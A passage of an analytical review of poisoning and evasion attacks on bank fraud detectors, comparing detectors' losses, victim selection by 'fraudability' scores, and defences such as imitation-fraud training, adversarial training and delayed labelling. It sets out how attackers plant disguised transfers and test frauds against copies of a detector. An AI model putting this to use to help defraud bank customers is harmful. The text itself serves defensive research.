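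Biarese's results are stronger evidence that the forest's advantage does not hold for forests in general. Paladini and colleagues had chosen their models by a score that put far more weight on missed frauds than on false alarms. Biarese chose models by F-score, which weights the two equally, and the ranking reversed.

| Detector | Paladini and colleagues, black-box | Biarese, black-box |
|---|---|---|
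| Random forest | €55,000 | €3.26 million |
| XGBoost | €187,000 | €2.69 million |
| Logistic regression | €256,000 | €0.69 million |
| Support vector machine | €291,000 | €0.61 million |
| Neural network | €267,000 | €0.17 million |

In one set of Biarese's black-box tests, the random forest protected only 19% of the victims from Monti's attack, while the neural network protected all of them. The two projects differ in other ways, including the features, so their totals are not comparable. But a bank that chose a random forest because of the published study, then tuned it to reduce false alarms, could have the weakest detector of the five.

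The forest's resistance also depended heavily on secrecy. White-box attackers stole 4.7 to 6.3 times as much against it as black-box attackers using the same strategy. Against the neural network, they stole only about twice as much on average.

### How many records the attacker planted

Paladini and colleagues report the poison as a share of all transfers, in parts per million. For the greedy black-box attack on the active learning system, the figure is 135.20 (0.01352%), or about 64 of 475,767 transfers.

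By the same conversion, the black-box and gray-box attacks planted 55 to 114 records, or about two to four per victim. The white-box attacks planted 99 to 203, or about three to seven per victim.

Ordinary fraud could mislabel as many records as the attack did. The simulation covers the last two months of data, which contain about 36% of all transfers. If frauds were equally common throughout the data, about 1,700 of them fell in those months. The detectors missed 6–10% of these frauds before any poisoning, which would be roughly 110 to 170. A real bank would also store these as legitimate, at least until a customer complained. The main difference is that the attacker's records are concentrated on 30 people.

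These counts bear on the 2023 argument by Lunghi and colleagues that even many fraudsters working together could hardly inject enough transactions to affect a production model. One of the four authors worked at the payment company Worldline, so their view of the volumes deserves some weight. The Italian bank's dataset is also small by card-payment standards. In the 75 million payments that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied, fraudsters would need about 18,000 undetected frauds to match the highest share in the black-box and gray-box runs.

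The argument about volume holds up well for attacks meant to make a detector unreliable in general. To contribute even 1% of the Italian bank's data, an attacker would need nearly 4,800 accepted frauds, or about 160 from each of the 30 victims. Most of the experiments on card and crowdturfing data that did serious damage used larger shares. Paladini and colleagues did not measure how the poisoned detectors treated everyone else's transfers, so their results don't show whether the attack reduced general reliability.

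A few dozen false records could be enough for a targeted attack, which only has to change how the detector treats transfers like the attacker's next fraud. The bank simulation shows that an attacker can plant that many records while stealing large sums, but it is harder to tell whether the records made the later thefts possible.

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi and colleagues, 2025) raises a more practical objection to the Milan group's earlier evasion attacks, which require malware on the victim's device so that the attacker can read past payments. Installing malware is much harder than stealing or cloning a card, and it limits how many people one fraudster can attack. A surrogate also needs labelled fraud data, which few attackers could get. The poisoning attack needs both the victims' histories and a surrogate, so the same objection applies to it. *FRAUD-RLA* also cites evidence that most card fraudsters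 do not seem to adapt their first fraud to the cardholder's habits, perhaps because they know nothing about those habits.

In a doctoral thesis on attacks against card fraud detection, Lunghi (2025) concludes that standard attacks fail in this field because attackers know too little, but that attacks designed for it can work. In a chapter of *Data Engineering for Data Science*, Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026) still consider it unclear how well most published attacks apply to security problems. In the chapter's abstract, they neither repeat nor withdraw the 2023 argument about poisoning.

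The need for malware would probably keep this attack from spreading to thousands of customers, but the simulation used only 30 victims, which an organised group could plausibly manage. The malware requirement therefore limits the number of people at risk more than the loss to each of them.

### Poisoning or repeated evasion

Every reported run includes retraining, so none shows how much the attacker would have stolen if the detector had never learned from the frauds. The timing of the detections suggests that plain evasion decided much of the outcome. In 34 of the 36 black-box and gray-box combinations of detector and strategy, the median flagged fraud came within the first 14 days, so at least half of the frauds caught in those combinations came before the bank had retrained on any of the attacker's records.

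The victims lost to those early detections are also mostly the ones the detector protects well, so the attacker goes on stealing from the others. Suppose the detector misses 90% of frauds against 15 of the victims and 30% against the other 15. The first round of frauds succeeds 60% of the time. On average, 13.5 victims from the first group and 4.5 from the second remain, so a second round succeeds 75% of the time. The detector has not changed, but the higher success rate makes it look as if the attack has weakened it.

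No victims drop out of the white-box runs, so this effect cannot explain why the thefts grew there. The growth might come from the attacker's rules, which raise the size and number of the frauds after each round. If every increase went through in full, the takings would grow by the equivalent of 57–85% a week, depending on the strategy. The white-box thefts grew by an average of 44–91% a week. The detector still had to accept the larger frauds, but changes in the victims' histories may have been enough to make them look normal.

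In the black-box and gray-box runs, the greedy attacker took 44–49% more money than the conservative one, although both planted about the same number of records, between 85 and 89 on average. This also gives little support to the idea that the detector gradually comes to treat the attacker's records as normal, since that should have favored the conservative attacker. Two months may be too short for a cautious approach to show an advantage.

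The neural network in the white-box setting probably provides the best evidence that retraining frequency affects losses. Losses were €461,355–€555,422 when the bank retrained every two weeks and €728,843–€913,697 when it retrained every week. However, more frequent retraining also gives the attacker more rounds in which to raise the sums, and the other detectors showed no such increase.

Biarese's software can simulate both evasion and poisoning attacks, but the evasion attack stops before the first retraining, so a comparison would be between a short attack and a long one.

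Whatever the cause, both the thefts and the number of poisoned records are probably too high, because the simulated victims never complain.

### Customers who are easier to defraud

The victims in the bank simulation were chosen at random, but a detector does not protect all customers equally well. *FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to predict which customers a detector protects badly. They tested it on more than three million purchases by over 500,000 users of a real shopping platform. Their attacks were evasion attacks, not poisoning.

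They first trained a surrogate detector, an autoencoder that read ten purchases in order, on the purchases of a sample of users. They assumed only that most of these purchases were genuine. They then inserted artificial frauds at different points in each user's history and used the amount of money the surrogate let through as the user's fraudability score. Finally, they trained a second model to predict the score from a summary of a user's past activity, so they could rank new users without simulating frauds against each one. A week of purchases was enough to train this model to predict scores with a low average error.

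Doytshman and colleagues compared attacks on high-scoring users with attacks on users picked at random. The gain depended on how well the attacker disguised the frauds.

| Type of fraud | Increase in success rate | Increase in money stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Random purchases | 58% | 166% |
| Purchases designed to evade the detector | 19% | 30% |

The designed frauds already escaped detection 92–98% of the time, so there was less to gain from choosing the victims. The paper's abstract reports a 54% increase in profit, which matches neither row.

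The score depends on a customer's whole pattern of spending and on what the defender wants to prevent. Doytshman and colleagues suggest that a platform could base it on the amount stolen, the share of frauds that get past the detector, or the time to detection. They tested one of these three. Frauds against a customer who rarely loses much money could still take a long time to detect.

A bank attacker who could choose among many compromised accounts might therefore do better than the simulation suggests, and would lose fewer victims in the first round. The bank could also use the same scores. Doytshman and colleagues propose asking high-scoring customers for a second proof of identity, sending more of their payments to human experts, or flagging their payments at a lower level of suspicion. Flagging at a lower level would raise more false alarms about those customers, but not about others.

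## Defences tested against the bank attack

Paladini and colleagues also designed a defence, which trains the detector on imitation frauds before an attack begins. Against attackers with black-box or gray-box knowledge, it cut average losses by more than half for five of their six detectors, and losses with XGBoost were close to zero, but the detectors raised more false alarms. They also tried two standard defences against the same attack, and neither helped.

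### Training on imitation frauds

The bank trains its detector as usual, then picks genuine transfers at random from the period since the last retraining and turns each one into an imitation fraud. It keeps the sender, amount and time, which an attacker who has studied the victim can match, and changes details that an impostor can't easily match, such as the receiving account and its country, the internet connection, and whether the customer confirmed the transfer by text message. In the study's example, a customer sent €3,100 to an Italian account at 18:03 one day in October 2014. The imitation has the same customer, amount and time, but the money goes to a Spanish account through a different internet provider, with no text message confirmation.

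Next, the bank calculates each imitation's aggregated features from the customer's history and runs the imitation through the detector. It discards the imitations that the detector flags. Those that the detector misses replace the original transfers in the training data, labelled as fraud, and the bank trains the detector again. The algorithm, features and settings stay the same, so the method works with any of the six detectors. The bank repeats the procedure at every retraining.

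Some imitations represent an attacker's first theft from a customer, and others represent later thefts. To imitate a later theft, the bank picks a customer it has already used. Each detail it changes has a 50% chance of repeating its value from the previous imitation, as if the attacker had used the same account or connection again. When the bank calculates the customer's history, it temporarily counts the earlier imitations as legitimate, because it would treat a real theft it had missed the same way.

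The defence assumes that the training data contain no disguised frauds before the attack starts. Paladini and colleagues consider this realistic because a bank can have experts check its records, as theirs did. A social network can get reliable labels by posing as a customer of a crowdturfing site, but a bank can't, and some frauds stay hidden for years. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) describes company frauds that regulators exposed up to 16 years later. Missed frauds already in a bank's data would resemble the imitations but carry the opposite label. Paladini and colleagues didn't test how much this would weaken the defence.

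The bank must also know roughly how the attack works, though not which strategy or surrogate the attacker uses. The researchers also had frauds from their own white-box attacks, and they used each detector's errors on these to decide how many imitations to add. They chose the share that gave the fewest errors without more than doubling the false positives. A real bank would have no such sample from a future attacker, so the published settings may work better against this attack than against others.

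### How much money the defence saved

The table gives the average loss over the greedy, medium and conservative strategies, with the change from the undefended detector in brackets. The second column gives the share of the detector's fraud examples that were imitations.

| Detector | Imitations | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 10% | €1,300 (−99%) | €0 (−100%) | €102,000 (−76%) |
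| Random forest | 30% | €3,800 (−93%) | €14,000 (−83%) | €89,000 (−70%) |
| Support vector machine | 50% | €25,000 (−91%) | €36,000 (−86%) | €247,000 (−73%) |
| Logistic regression | 40% | €63,000 (−75%) | €87,000 (−72%) | €295,000 (−56%) |
| Neural network | 20% | €114,000 (−57%) | €97,000 (−65%) | €326,000 (−35%) |
| Active learning | 20% | €49,000 (−6%) | €25,000 (−56%) | €207,000 (−24%) |

The active learning system benefited least from the defence. Against the conservative black-box attacker, its average loss rose by 31.89%, from €46,622 to €61,491. This could be chance, since the detector protected 76 of the 90 victims with the defence and 75 without it, and the attacker picked victims at random. The system's design may also explain the result, because its autoencoder learns without fraud labels, so the imitations can train only its other component, the random forest. The forest on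 its own benefited far more.

With the defence, white-box attackers stole 18% to 84% less, depending on the detector and strategy. The detectors still didn't flag any of their frauds, because these attackers test each fraud on an exact copy of the detector and submit only those it accepts. The defence leaves fewer acceptable frauds to find, and in one run against XGBoost, the attacker found none.

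The defence makes it more valuable to keep the detector secret from attackers. With the defence, XGBoost's losses were 77 times as high against white-box attackers as against black-box ones, compared with 2.3 times as high without it.

### The price in false alarms

The defended detectors wrongly flagged 13% to 83% more legitimate transfers than before. An honest customer's transfer to a new person from a new phone looks much like one of the imitations, so a detector that learns to flag the imitations will also flag some honest transfers. Most of the detectors still caught ordinary frauds about as well as before.

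Whether the defence is worth its extra false alarms depends on how often such attacks happen. Without it, XGBoost would raise about 8,500 false alarms in the two months of the simulation. An increase within the reported range would add 1,100 to 7,000. The defence cut XGBoost's average black-box loss by about €185,000, which is €26 to €164 for each additional alarm. A bank that expected one such attack every two months would save money even with 7,000 extra alarms, if checking each one cost less than €26. If it expected one attack every two years, the limit would be about €2.

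The defence may work simply because it makes detectors raise more alarms. Among the undefended detectors, those with the most false alarms lost the least money. Paladini and colleagues didn't compare each defended detector with an undefended one set to raise as many alarms, which would have been a fair test. Their figures suggest, however, that the extra alarms are only part of the explanation. The undefended active learning system flagged 9.4% of legitimate transfers and lost €53,000 to black-box attackers, while XGBoost with the defence flagged at most 9.2% and lost €1,300.

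### Why later frauds still get through

The defence mainly stops an attacker's first attempts. In the black-box and gray-box runs, the median flagged fraud came two to five days into the attack, long before the first retraining. Attackers whose first frauds passed could often continue, sometimes with larger sums. In the greedy gray-box runs against the support vector machine, the detector flagged at least one fraud against 86 of the 90 victims, but the attacker still took €96,294 per run from about 14 accepted frauds, or roughly €7,000 each. Without the defence, the attacker took €304,903 from about 93 accepted frauds, or roughly €3,300 each.

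Paladini and colleagues again blame the poisoned training data, but it contained only 14 false records among 476,000 transfers, so the changes in the victims' own histories probably matter more. The remaining victims are also likely the ones the detector protects worst.

The imitations prepare the detector poorly for this stage because each one keeps the amount of a genuine transfer, while the attacker raises the sums from round to round. Paladini and colleagues kept the imitations general so that the defence wouldn't simply copy their simulated attacker's rules. They suggest adding more imitations of later thefts as time goes on, or making each imitation larger than the last one against the same customer.

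### Why two standard defences failed

One standard defence is to remove unusual records before training, using an anomaly detector that has learned what normal data look like from a small trusted sample. Paladini and colleagues tested an autoencoder and a nearest-neighbour method with six fraud detectors and three levels of attacker knowledge, making 36 comparisons. Average losses rose in 18 and fell in 18, as one would expect from chance. The changes ranged from a fall of 32% to a rise of 46%, and the researchers attribute them to the choice of victims.

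Anomaly detection fails against this attack because the poisoned transactions look normal. The attacker chose each amount and time to match the victim's habits. Every fraud that reached the training data had also passed the bank's own detector, which had blocked many of the frauds that stood out.

The other standard defence, adversarial training, adds altered records as the imitation method does, but it calculates the alterations. For each training record *x*, it creates a second version

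*x*′ = *x* + ε × sign(∇ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*))),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the penalty with respect to the features. This moves each feature a small distance ε in whichever direction makes the detector's answer worse. The detector then learns to minimise

αℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*)) + (1 − α)ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*′)),

where α is the weight given to the original record. Because the method needs a gradient, Paladini and colleagues tested it only on the neural network. Losses rose by 13% in the black-box setting and fell by 4% in the gray-box and 6% in the white-box setting.

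Adversarial training makes small calculated changes to every feature, and may create combinations that no real transfer could produce. Fraud changes the features differently. When a transfer goes to a new account, the features that describe earlier transfers to that account all change together, often by a lot. For example, the number of times the customer has paid the account might drop from five to zero while the amount stays the same.

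It also prepares the bank for gradient-based attacks, which are usually weaker. Biarese found that attackers stole far less with these than with attacks that used only the surrogate's decisions, except when they had white-box knowledge.

Adversarial training can work better if it alters the raw fields of a payment and then recalculates the features. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023) tested this against evasion attacks on real card payments. The method prevented performance drops of about 30% under moderate attacks, and reduced performance by less than 7% when there was no attack.

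Adversarial training with small calculated changes has also done poorly against attacks by real fraudsters. In *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used data from a large online payment company where a wave of evasion attacks in January 2023 doubled the rate of losses. They trained a neural network on earlier payments and tested it on the two months that included the attacks. Its F-score was 0.550 without any defence and 0.516 with the kind of adversarial training that Paladini and colleagues had tried. Two other versions of adversarial training also lowered the score, and a third raised it to 0.583.

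Tan and colleagues' own system, GAMER, reached 0.683. It adds a second model that ignores some features at random and relies less on those that are cheap to fake. The second model uses each feature with probability

min(1, *C*/*G*),

where *C* is the cost of faking the feature and *G* is what a fraudster gains by faking it if the detector uses it. If faking a feature costs €40 and gains €50, the model uses it 80% of the time. When the two models disagree strongly, GAMER takes this as a sign of faked features and normally follows the second model.

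### An attacker who adapts to the defence

Paladini and colleagues left adaptive attackers to future work. Their white-box attacker knew about the defence but still drafted frauds by the old rules, then checked them against an exact copy of the defended detector. An attacker who also changed those rules might steal more than the white-box attacker did.

The defence depends on its assumption about which details an impostor can't match. For simplicity, its imitations cover only frauds from the attacker's own connection, not transfers that malware redirects. Ventura's attacker, who controlled the connection and the receiving account, would also leave fewer of the differences that the detector learns from the imitations. A stronger test would use that attacker, with a surrogate also trained on imitation frauds.

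Randomness in the detector might limit an adaptive attacker. GAMER picks features at random, so even an attacker who knew everything else about it couldn't be certain that a fraud would pass. If each fraud had a 5% chance of being flagged, the bank would protect about 30% of victims within seven frauds each, whereas the white-box attacker in the Milan study never lost a victim. Tan and colleagues tested GAMER only against evasion, so its effect on poisoning is unknown.

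After the payment company deployed GAMER, fraudsters' estimated costs rose by about 20% and daily attack attempts fell by 10–20%. Regulatory data showed that some attackers had moved to other payment platforms.

### Cleaning the data and certified defences

Exact copies are the easiest poison to detect. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) tested newer versions of TabPFN and TabICL, which read labelled examples when they make a prediction. The attacker planted copies of one chosen record with the wrong label. On a sample of the public card data, one copy reversed 63% of TabPFN's correct predictions and 55% of TabICL's, and three copies reversed all of them. These percentages come from fewer than 30 payments per model, at most five of them frauds.

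Before each prediction, Alparslan's defence checks whether the labelled examples contain an exact duplicate of the record being classified. It found every poison record in all 30 of the study's datasets, and raised an alarm for an average of 2% of records when there was no attack. Alparslan acknowledges that the defence would miss a record that resembled the target without duplicating it. It would therefore be little use against the bank attack, in which the attacker drafts new transfers instead of copying old ones.

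Other evidence on cleaning is weaker. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) say defences restored accuracy on poisoned image and insurance-fraud data by 15–20% on average, but their results cover only clean and poisoned models, not defended ones. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* proposes BayesClean, a cleaning method that uses the model's uncertainty to find well-hidden poison. BayesClean beat existing defences, but on models that predict numbers, not on fraud detectors.

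A certified defence comes with a proof that a limited number of false records can't change a decision. Paladini and colleagues suggest studying whether such guarantees are possible for their method. One simple approach is to divide the training data among many detectors and let them vote. The bank would have to keep all of a customer's transfers in the same detector's training data, because one false transfer changes the features of that customer's later ones. The 30 victims in the simulation could then corrupt at most 30 detectors, so if 61 detectors would all have agreed without the attack, the majority decision would stay the same.

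With this protection, each of the 61 detectors would learn from about 7,800 transfers. Fraud is so rare that only about 80 of those would be frauds, so each detector would probably be less accurate. The proof would also cover only the training. An undetected theft would still change the victim's history, and the next transfer to the same account would look familiar to all 61 detectors.

### Waiting before trusting a label

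A bank could also keep unchecked transfers out of the training data until customers have had time to complain. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the usual delay for card fraud at days or weeks. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reports that reliable labels can take weeks or months and still be incomplete. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) tracks how many fraud reports on payments have arrived after 30, 60, 90 and 120 days. These papers treat the delay as an obstacle to detection and don't measure how much poisoned data a bank could keep out by waiting.

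The weights that the Milan detectors give to older transfers suggest that a bank need not lose much by waiting to train on new ones. A transfer from 30 days ago counts 85% as much as a new one, and one from 60 days ago counts 72% as much. A bank that waited two months would have kept the attacker's frauds out of training for almost the entire simulation. It would keep them out permanently only if the victims complained in that time, which the simulated victims never do. The bank could still train on confirmed frauds at once, so only its data on honest customers would be out of date.

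Detectors that need no labels avoid the delay in getting them. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* describes a statistical method that can find organised abuse on the day it happens and isn't affected by false labels. But it relies on signs of coordination, which may be faint when an attacker imitates 30 separate customers.

Delaying training wouldn't stop thefts that succeed because of the victim's transfer history. To stop those, the bank would also have to leave unconfirmed transfers out of the history, so that a new receiving account would still look new two months later. But then a tenant's second and third rent payments to a new landlord would look as suspicious as the first.
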